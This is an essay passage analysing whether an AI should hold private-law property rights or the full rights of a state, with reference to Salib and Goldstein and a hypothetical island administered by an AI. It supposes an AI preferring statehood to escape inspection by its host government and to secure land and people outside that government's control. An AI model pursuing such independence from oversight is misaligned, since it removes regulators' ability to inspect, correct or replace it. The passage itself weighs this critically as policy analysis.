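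Statehood would remove most of these safeguards. Subject to any treaties it has joined, a state may buy weapons, keep secrets and improve its own technology. No foreign regulator can inspect its government's computers without its permission. Anyone persuaded by Salib and Goldstein's argument for private-law rights therefore has a reason to be wary of an AI government with the full rights of a state.

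An AI might still prefer statehood because a parliament that grants property rights can repeal them. Salib and Goldstein answer that governments rarely tax foreign companies so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because they would lose the benefits of trade. This gives an AI some protection, but only while the trade is valuable. A state's basic rights do not depend on any one parliament, but they have no equivalent of a bailiff to enforce them. An AI whose main risk is customers who don't pay would be better off with a domestic court. An AI whose main risk is its host government would have more reason to want a state, but would first need land and people outside that government's control.

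Private-law rights would let the AI sell its services as an administrator on the island, but would give it no authority over the 3,000 residents. They would also not help residents who wanted to choose their own government without the mainland's interference. Statehood would protect that choice, including a later decision to replace the AI.
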